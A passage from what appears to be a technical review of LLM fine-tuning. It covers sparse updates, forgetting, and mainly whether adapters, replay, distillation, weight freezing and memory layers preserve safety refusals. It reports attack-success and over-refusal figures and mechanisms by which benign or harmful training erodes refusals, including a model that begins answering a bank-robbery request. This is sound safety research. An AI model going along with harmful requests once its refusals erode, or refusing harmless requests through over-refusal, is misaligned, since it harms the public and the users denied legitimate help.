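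Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each of two kinds of training, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They counted some methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed lay in almost every matrix, and the changes had nearly full rank.

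Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs with all other weights frozen. The new models were almost identical to the originals and scored slightly higher. But they had used the finished runs to identify the weights, so the result does not yet show which weights to choose in advance. Two runs with different random seeds changed sets of weights that overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

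Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00002 can be rounded away. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a 32-bit format and got equally good models with no sparsity.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a method suited to bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. But the visible changes fell in similar places even when runs used different data and algorithms, so rounding doesn't explain everything. These changes tended to fall outside the weights that contribute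 most to a matrix's largest singular components. Confining reinforcement learning to those weights gave the worst results. Training small weights outside that group came close to full training, which is consistent with the case for choosing small weights.

The sparsity is still useful for storage and transmission. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a system that sends only the changed weights from the machines that train a model to those that run it, with no loss of information.

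### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new skill only with large drops in those scores.

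Their explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning might raise A to 73.5% and B to 24.5%. Supervised training on examples that all use B might produce 1% and 97%. Both models are now right 98% of the time, but the second has changed much more. The KL divergence from the original model, written π₀, to the new one, π, measures the difference:

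KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y)/π(y)], summed over the answers y

It is about 0.30 for the first model and 2.60 for the second.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a small image network that had to label digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. When they used supervised training with the correct labels that would change the network least, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers used in training, and supervised training can gain it too.

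*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Many reinforcement learning programs include an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it usually made little difference. Forgetting was lower because the model trained on its own current answers. Supervised training on answers collected once from the original model still caused considerable forgetting, while collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. The paper's measure of forgetting includes two safety tests, but the main comparison averages them with tests of other abilities.

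*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with an old and a new kind of answer. Under supervised training on new answers alone, the best fit gives the old kind a probability of zero. If a share λ of the training data consists of old answers, the best fit gives the old kind a probability of λ. The reinforcement learning objective preserves old answers, but the analysis assumes a target that already includes them.

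Despite this advantage, reinforcement learning can still cause severe forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. They argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is, because some used old benchmarks that were probably in the models' pretraining data and others tested only a narrow range of tasks.

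### Weights trained, size of change and change in outputs

People may call an update small because it trains few weights, changes those weights only slightly, or barely changes the model's outputs, but none of these properties guarantees the others.

Training a few weights can change a model's behaviour substantially. Thinking Machines found that reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning. They estimate that each scored attempt supplies about one bit of information, so 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for their 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million numbers, more than enough to store that information. Training fewer weights can also have worse side effects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that after a Qwen model was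 trained on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned with an adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

The size of the change is also a poor guide. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well different measurements predicted forgetting. A score of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Measurement | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
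| Change in weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

An update's effect depends on its direction and location as well as its size. A rank-1 update baᵀ changes a layer's output by (a·x)b, so it has no effect on an input at right angles to a, however large b is. Xie and Alanwar compared updates of equal size in different layers, and those in layers above the intruder threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those below it. The effect can also grow abruptly with an update's strength. One of their Llama adapters gave a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 6.3 at half strength, 7.2 at full strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times full strength.

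Outputs are the most direct thing to measure, but the choice of inputs matters. KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting less well in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models (0.71) than in the digit network. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger divergence went with more forgetting after training on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following after training on another. Each comparison included only six trained models, so these results cast doubt on divergence as a predictor of forgetting but don't rule it out.

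Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence should be measured on the old task, and prove a limit on how far the old score can change:

|change in old score| ≤ B√(HD/2)

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task, measured on answers the earlier model would write. For a pass-or-fail task with answers of up to 100 tokens, a D of 0.0002 guarantees that the pass rate changes by at most 10 percentage points. The divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar. To use this bound for refusals, a developer would need to measure D on harmful requests, which a set of new medical facts or programming exercises would rarely contain.

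## Whether methods that forget less also keep refusals

Studies of low-forgetting methods nearly always test whether a model keeps its knowledge and problem-solving ability. A developer also needs to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests, such as those for help building a bomb or committing fraud. A model can keep its abilities and still stop refusing, because answering a harmful request takes the same knowledge and fluency as answering a harmless one.

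### What studies of forgetting measure

In the sparse memory experiments, Lin and colleagues measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Goyal and colleagues used NaturalQuestions and GSM8K, and Gupta and colleagues used TriviaQA and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Gupta and colleagues warn that other abilities, such as following instructions or writing code, may decline differently from the two they measured.

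Newer work on N-gram tables uses similar tests. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, trained a small network that writes new text into a model's table without computing gradients, and kept the changes in a separate patch that an operator can clear. Over 35,000 writes, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about half a percentage point or less after the model moved on to later ones, but the table had stored little about the earlier tasks in the first place. Wu tested the method on news reports, a series of seven language tasks and long conversations, none of which involves refusals.

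As of early December 2026, no arXiv preprint appears to measure refusals or values after sparse memory fine-tuning. The method has some of the best scores on forgetting, but it is unknown whether it also preserves refusals.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run on the Qwen chat model to which Gupta and colleagues added memory. Researchers would need to measure refusals in the released model, again after the preparatory training of the new layers, and again after training on the medical questions. The preparatory training uses general assistant replies, and training on similar material has weakened refusals in other models.

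A model may lose its ability to do arithmetic without losing its refusals, or the reverse, yet some papers treat a capability score as evidence about safety. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model scored 0% on SVAMP, another set of maths problems, after full fine-tuning. The paper interprets this as forgotten safety training, and concludes that adapters "inherently preserve" such training and that companies in regulated industries must use them.

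### Steady scores and failing refusals

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured both kinds of retention in the same models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with adapters on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They repeated this with six training methods and tested the model after each dataset.

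Every method had an average HellaSwag score between 77.9% and 78.3% and a score between 84.7% and 84.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. But the attack success rate on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, ranged from 18.3% to 44.2%, compared with 3.2% for the released model. The methods with the highest and lowest attack success rates had the same HellaSwag score.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests while keeping its ability to recognise them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data. For each released model, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe unchanged to the versions trained from that model.

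At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The versions differed a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. There, the separation had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points, compared with 87% in the others. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information the activations carry, which may differ from what the model uses.

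### Losing refusals through an adapter

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied the case where a company aligns a model and then fine-tunes it on customers' data. They trained the base version of LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones.

They then trained the aligned model on one of three customer tasks: 5,000 maths problems from GSM8K, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. Every method they compared used a rank-8 adapter. They averaged the attack success rate over three collections of harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers.

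Alssum and colleagues used plain adapter training on data that contained nothing harmful. The attack success rate was 66.0% after training on maths, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after film reviews. Confining the update to a small adapter therefore did not protect the model's refusals.

The 66.0% figure probably overstates the danger that maths data poses to a typical released chat model, which has had far more safety training. When Cao and colleagues trained seven such models on GSM8K, harmful compliance stayed within a few points of its original level in six of them and rose by 23 to 35 points in the seventh, OLMo-2-13B. But they trained for only 200 steps, compared with roughly 3,000 in the experiment by Alssum and colleagues, so the models' safety training may not explain the whole difference.

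Training on general instructions weakened refusals more than training on maths did. In 54 of 63 adapter runs on general or coding instructions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank, both as released and after training on 1,600 maths problems. After training on 1,600 general instructions, it began its answer by advising the user to research the bank's security.

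Adapters, which usually forget less than full fine-tuning, also preserved more refusals. When Cao and colleagues trained this Llama model on instructions, it complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after adapter training and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Both ranges were far above the released model's 0.7%.

### Elastic weight consolidation, distillation and replay

Alssum and colleagues tested whether several methods from research on catastrophic forgetting also protect refusals. Each method adds something to ordinary training, which only reduces the loss on the customer's data.

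Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that matter to the aligned model's safety training:

loss = customer loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i in the aligned model, Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, moving a weight with an F of 100 by 0.01 adds 0.005 to the loss. A weight with an F of 1 can move ten times as far for the same penalty. This is a simplified way to avoid the steep directions of the matrix H described earlier. It uses a separate number for each weight and ignores how changes to different weights combine.

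Distillation compares the new model's activations with those of the aligned model:

loss = customer loss + β‖h(x) − h*(x)‖²

The input x comes from the customer's own data, and h(x) and h*(x) are the last hidden states of the new and aligned models. The method allows any combination of weight changes that keeps these states close, and it needs no stored safety examples.

Replay with stored logits does use safety examples. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before softmax turns them into probabilities. The company saves some harmful requests and refusals together with the aligned model's logits, z, and adds a penalty when the new model's logits, f, differ from them:

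loss = customer loss + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here x comes from the saved safety examples. The text of a refusal records only one word at each position, while the logits also record how strongly the model favoured every alternative. Alssum and colleagues saved 250 examples for the maths and film-review tasks and 500 for programming.

The results on harmless data were as follows:

| Method | Attack success after maths | After film reviews | After programming | Maths problems solved |
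|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter training | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Distillation | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Replay with stored logits | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation was the least effective of the three. After maths training, the model had learned nearly as much maths as with plain training but still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. After programming training, it answered far fewer, but it solved only 8.5% of programming problems, compared with 20.7% after plain training. A stronger penalty might have preserved more refusals during maths training, but the model would probably have learned less maths.

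Distillation preserved most refusals, which is surprising because it never shows the model a harmful request during customer training. It only keeps the model's activations on maths problems close to those of the aligned model. Distillation also reduced how much maths the model learned, while replay reduced it less and preserved refusals best.

Alssum and colleagues also tried merging the aligned and customer-trained models by keeping, for each weight, whichever change from the base model was larger. This left an attack success rate of 16.0% after maths. Another method, A-GEM, uses stored safety examples to correct the direction of each update. If g is the gradient on the customer's data and s is the gradient on the safety examples, it checks whether g·s is negative, which means that the update would increase the safety loss. If so, it removes the conflicting part:

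g ← g − (g·s / ‖s‖²)s

The attack success rate after maths was then only 0.9%.

### When customers' data contain harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues next replaced some of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. When these made up 10% of the data, plain training raised the attack success rate to between 77% and 87%, depending on the task. Replay kept it between 1.7% and 5.9%. A-GEM did much worse than it had on harmless data, with rates of up to 16.6%.

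They raised the harmful share further for the maths task:

| Harmful share of the data | Plain adapter training | Distillation | Replay with stored logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

Distillation failed when the harmful share of the training data was somewhere between 10% and 20%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that matching the aligned model becomes hard when the training data differ greatly from the data that model learned from. Distillation also has no safety examples to counteract the harmful ones. Replay does, and it still worked well with very few of them. With a harmful share of 10%, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

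Alssum and colleagues report the same three attack success rates for distillation (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%) with harmless data and with data that is 10% harmful. One set may be a copying error, because identical rates would be a remarkable coincidence and the separate maths comparison gives 2.8% for harmless data. Such an error would not affect the collapse when 20% of the data is harmful.

### The cost in unnecessary refusals

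A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. The usual tests contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

With a harmful share of 10%, models trained with replay refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of such requests, depending on the customer's task. Models trained with distillation refused between 1.4% and 3.0%, and those with plain training refused about 1%. Alssum and colleagues do not give the aligned model's over-refusal rate before customer training, so some of these refusals may come from the original safety training rather than from replay.

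Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two forms of replay. One trains the model to reproduce the text of supplied answers, and the other trains it to match the released model's logits. They trained adapters on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, merging each adapter before starting the next. The 500 replay examples included 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. The table gives averages over three task orders:

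| Method | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Plain adapter training | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Matching logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Training on supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

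Matching logits kept each model close to its released behaviour. This was useful for Llama, which already refused most harmful requests, but Mistral continued to answer nearly half of them. Alssum and colleagues avoided this problem by aligning their model first. After training on supplied answers, Mistral answered far fewer harmful requests than it had at release and Llama slightly fewer, but both models also refused many more harmless ones. On a harder over-refusal test, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13.0% to 66.4%.

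The ordinary task scores barely reflected these differences. Mistral's average score on the programming task was between 53.2 and 54.1 for all four training methods, although its attack success rate ranged from 1.0% to 69.6%.

The mix of replay examples affects both over-refusal and attack success. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used both forms of replay on Mistral and made half of the examples harmless, over-refusal on the harder test fell by 11 to 15 points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples doesn't always make a model safer, and that too many make it reject harmless questions.

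The wording of refusals may also affect whether they survive later training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with the same few words. When they trained a model on a fixed refusal, it learned the sentence within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. They argue that the model has learned a stock phrase that has little connection to the request and that later training can easily overwrite.

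Zhang and colleagues then trained models on refusals that explain why the particular request is harmful. In all three of their main comparisons, these refusals held up better than the alternatives after further training on harmless data. Better safety examples before release therefore helped, but after the further training the models still gave harmful answers to between 59% and 70% of test requests.

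### Which training examples erode refusals

Bach and colleagues looked for a way to protect refusals without any safety examples. They asked whether some harmless examples do more damage than others, and scored each one by the length of its gradient in the released model:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖

The size of an example's gradient measures how strongly its question and answer push on the model's weights. Separate models were trained on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a dataset of general instructions, selected in three ways. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the largest gradients, 9.8% with a random selection and 4.9% with gradients near the median. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

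The most damaging examples mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. An aligned model tends to write a full reply, so a one-word answer is far from what it would produce. Bach and colleagues suggest that these examples push the model back towards its behaviour before post-training. In Llama, training on them did move the output distribution closer to the base model's and further from the released model's.

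The size of the gradient was only part of the problem. Gradient clipping, which limits the length of each update, reduced Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2% over the sequence of four datasets. Leaving out the examples with unusually large or small gradients reduced it to 10.2%. Training only on the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but the models learned less.

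Bach and colleagues compared their selection method with others over the full sequence. They used AdvBench for all three models and also tested Llama on HarmBench:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 27.8% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 27.7% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 31.0% | 14.1% |
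| Orthogonal adapters | 16.5% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty discourages changes in the model's output distribution. Orthogonal adapters confine each new task's weight updates to directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

Elastic weight consolidation probably had little effect on Llama's safety, although it more than halved the attack success rate for Qwen2.5. Bach and colleagues write that the method "notably worsens safety on LLaMA-3.1", but the figures they cite show a small improvement, from 44.2% without it to 40.2% with it. They may have had the HarmBench result in mind, which was worse with the method (31.0%) than without it (27.8%). Both differences are small compared with the variation in the results.

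### Protecting weights and rehearsing behaviour

These experiments support a distinction between protecting weights and rehearsing the behaviour a developer wants to keep. Elastic weight consolidation protects weights. In the experiment by Alssum and colleagues, it used safety data to decide which weights mattered, but the model still lost many of its refusals during maths training. Many small changes that each seem minor can add up to a large change in behaviour. When 10% of the maths data was harmful, SafeLoRA, which also restricts weight changes, left an attack success rate of 24.4%, compared with 2.3% for replay.

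Replay lets the weights move in any direction, but the loss rises if the model's response to a stored harmful request changes. This direct check on behaviour probably explains why replay also preserved refusals when the customer's data taught the opposite.

Training the new model to match the old one on ordinary inputs is a less dependable way to keep refusals. Distillation worked in experiments by Alssum and colleagues until too much of the new data was harmful, while the KL penalty barely helped in those by Bach and colleagues. The two methods compare different quantities, and their penalties may have had very different strengths. But neither compares the models' responses to harmful requests unless the new data include some.

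Restricting which weights change can still help keep refusals. Orthogonal adapters roughly halved the success rate of attacks on Llama without any safety examples. A developer can also combine confinement with rehearsal, as Alssum and colleagues did by training only an adapter in their replay runs. Sparse memory fine-tuning restricts which weights change but includes no rehearsal, so its low forgetting scores are weak evidence of whether it would keep refusals. The adapter results cannot settle the question either because, unlike an adapter, a memory slot affects only the tokens that read it.

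### Refusals and other values

A safeguard can protect refusals without improving truthfulness, which developers also train into a model. Bach and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For Qwen2.5, elastic weight consolidation cut the attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4% but left the TruthfulQA score almost unchanged, at 38.1% compared with 38.2%. Selecting examples with gradients near the median improved both.

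Alssum and colleagues, like Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, measured refusals, over-refusal and task performance, but not the other dispositions that Kaplan measured, such as whether a model accepts being stopped. Their replay examples covered only harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, so a model might keep all of the replayed refusals and still become more hostile or self-interested elsewhere, as happens in emergent misalignment. To protect other values through replay, a developer would need examples and separate tests for each of them.

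## Why frozen core weights do not guarantee unchanged behaviour

Models with frozen core weights have lost refusals after their adapters were trained on maths problems and general instructions. This contradicts the second premise of the case for confinement, that behaviour unrelated to the new material stays the same. It happens because each transformer layer works on the output of the layers below it. A frozen layer still computes the same function, but it may receive different inputs after an update.

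### How a module changes what frozen layers receive

Let hₗ be the residual stream after layer l, and let fₗ(hₗ₋₁) be what layer l adds to it. Suppose a module in layer m adds an extra vector δ. Layer m + 1 is frozen, yet its result changes by

h′ₘ₊₁ − hₘ₊₁ = δ + [fₘ₊₁(hₘ + δ) − fₘ₊₁(hₘ)]

The first δ passes straight through, and the bracket is the frozen layer's reaction to it. If δ is small, the bracket is roughly Jₘ₊₁δ, where the matrix Jₘ₊₁ holds the slopes of fₘ₊₁ at hₘ. Over all the remaining layers, up to layer n, the change becomes

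(I + Jₙ) … (I + Jₘ₊₂)(I + Jₘ₊₁)δ

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector as it is. The slopes depend on the text, so the same δ can fade away on one question and grow on another. Take a frozen unit that outputs 10 × max(0, z − 1), where z is one component of the residual stream. If z is 0.9, the unit outputs nothing. If the module adds 0.2, z becomes 1.1 and the unit outputs 1.0, five times the size of the original change.

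Attention can also carry the module's changes from one token to later ones, because a frozen attention layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, which the module alters. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) uses this route to trace where fine-tuned behaviour arises. It runs the original model without its adapter, but replaces the stored keys and values of earlier tokens with those from the adapted version. Every weight in use is then original, so any difference in the answer must come from the replaced keys and values.

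This effect does not reach layers below the module as long as the text is the same. *LiveLoRA* (2026) places adapters only in the last block, so for the same text, the vector entering that block is identical for every version of the adapter. The block's output can still differ, and once the model writes a different word, all its layers process different text.

### Modules that act everywhere and modules that act rarely

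An ordinary adapter adds BAx at every token, so δ is almost never exactly zero. With learned prompt vectors, a developer freezes the whole model and trains a few vectors that are placed before every input. All later tokens can attend to these vectors, so their effect is just as widespread.

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) compared two methods that train prompt vectors with low-rank adapters and with IA3, which trains vectors that rescale a model's keys, values and feed-forward activations. They made 235 versions of four chat models by training on harmless conversational data with the original weights frozen. Many versions differed in safety from the original model, some becoming safer and others less safe. Prompt vectors reduced safety more often than adapters or IA3 did. The results also varied greatly between models. Llama-3-8B was comparatively stable,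 Qwen2.5-7B became slightly safer, and Gemma-7B had the largest drop in safety.

Other designs limit when the module acts. The adapter in *Activated LoRA* (2025) switches on only after a particular token sequence appears. Earlier tokens keep the original model's exact keys and values, and text without the sequence gets the original output. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) stores each correction as a key and a value, with a radius around the key. If a layer's input falls within the radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

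A memory layer has no such radius. It always reads the k slots that match best, even if they match poorly, so it contributes at every token. But its contribution is the same as at release unless one of those slots has changed.

### When parameter locality implies behavioural locality

Let U be the set of slots that training changed, and let I(t) be the set of slots that the model reads at token t. Suppose that training altered only slot values, as in sparse memory fine-tuning, and left the keys, the query matrices and the core weights alone. Then:

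if I(t) and U have no slot in common at any token t, the output is identical to the released model's.

The layers below the memory layer compute what they did at release, so the memory layer receives the same vectors and selects the same slots. The values in those slots are unchanged, so the memory layer adds the same result, and every layer above it receives the same input as at release. If there are several memory layers, the same argument applies to each, from the bottom up. The values must be unchanged in the slots selected for the answer's tokens as well as the question's.

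How often a text meets this condition depends on which slots training changed. In the model used by Lin and colleagues, each token makes 128 reads from a million slots. If an update changes 500 slots and the model reads all slots equally often, a token misses all 500 with a probability of (1 − 0.0005)¹²⁸, or about 94%, but a text of 100 tokens has only about a 0.2% chance of missing them all. If general text reads the changed slots a hundred times less often than average, the chance for the whole text rises to about 94%. These figures are rough because real reads are not independent of each other. Even so, the guarantee covers far more texts when updates change rarely used slots, and it covers fewer texts as updates accumulate.

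Even when the condition fails, behaviour may not change noticeably, because the model may give a changed slot little weight or the gate may be nearly closed.

Even an update with perfect behavioural locality can affect refusals, because locality allows changes on inputs related to the new material. Suppose a company teaches a model its catalogue of pesticides. A request for help poisoning someone with one of them is related to that material, and the model will probably read some of the new slots when processing it. The update could therefore affect refusals about pesticides, where the company most needs them, even if the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same.

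### Freezing the weights that refusals depend on

If refusals depended on a small, known group of weights, a developer might protect them by freezing that group. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a group in Llama2-chat. They gave each weight w an importance score:

importance = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

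This score estimates how much the loss L would change if the weight w were set to zero. It was calculated once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary instructions. The selected weights ranked high on the harmful requests but not on the ordinary instructions.

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, accuracy dropped to about 35%, which means many of the weights that matter for refusals also matter for general accuracy.

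They then froze the safety-critical weights and trained the rest on a few harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table gives the resulting attack success rates:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped when the model was trained on 10 examples, but with 100 it made almost no difference, even when it covered two-thirds of the weights. The comparison counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase, so it may include some harmless replies. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If so, freezing the weights a behaviour depends on does not guarantee that the behaviour survives, because changes to other weights can bypass them.

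### Where a behaviour sits and where an update can change it

Earlier research on editing facts gave reason to doubt that protecting one location would be enough. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could state correctly. It located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence until the model can no longer complete it, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring back the right answer carry information about the fact. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

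Hase and colleagues then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. Edits succeeded in nearly every layer they tried, and the tracing results barely predicted where edits would work best. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

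They attribute this to information building up in the residual stream, which lets an edit in one layer override what other layers contribute. They studied only short factual prompts in two fairly small models, and refusals may behave differently. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a similar problem with attention heads, where editing some randomly chosen heads worked as well as editing those selected by a search.

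Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about refusals in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained six chat models on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing, then copied each original model's activations into its damaged version, one layer at a time. This restored refusals from a certain depth onward, which in Llama-3.1-8B was around the middle of the network.

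Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training. With 100 harmful examples, all six models still refused almost nothing. The frozen layers were unchanged, but the damage had moved into the layers above them. With freezing, however, another model rated fewer of the answers unsafe, and many answers without a refusal phrase contained a legal or ethical warning. When only 5% of Llama's training examples were harmful, the partly frozen model kept most of its refusals and still learned its task. Lee and colleagues therefore see freezing as useful when a few harmful examples enter the data by accident.

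Training an adapter on harmless data can also gradually weaken a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca. With an adapter, the model's attack success rate fell from 6.2% at release to 2.4% after 100 examples, then rose to 44.8% after 5,000. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge exam fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. Full fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 75.4% after 100 examples, so the adapter delayed the loss of refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B the adapter largely prevented that loss, and the rate rose only from 7.3% at release to 9.1% after 5,000 examples.

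Guo and colleagues also examined the layers of a Llama model that had received extra safety training before full fine-tuning on 100 examples. Signals for refusal words still rose through the layers, but signals for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model restored 96.9% of the gap between the two signals. This is weaker evidence of where in the model the failure arises than it seems, because almost nothing follows the final layer except conversion to token probabilities, so copying its activations copies nearly the whole answer.

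### A theory of drift into sensitive directions

Training on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. This is surprising because a random update would barely affect the directions in weight space that refusals depend on. If there are 100 such directions in a model with a billion weights, on average only a ten-millionth of the update's squared length lies in them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training can start out pointing away from these directions and then curve into them.

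They define alignment loss as the drop in the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses, such as refusals of harmful requests. For a small change in the weights from w₀ to w, it is approximately

½(w − w₀)ᵀF(w − w₀)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the model's answers to these requests. It plays the same role here as the curvature matrix H did for forgetting.

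Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, and let G be the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues set out three conditions:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all of F. The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in them. Each of these directions has a sensitivity of at least λ, and all the others together add up to at most a small number ε.
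2. Initial orthogonality: the first update nearly misses these directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the bending of the path points into them with a strength of at least γ, so ‖F^½PGg‖ ≥ γ.

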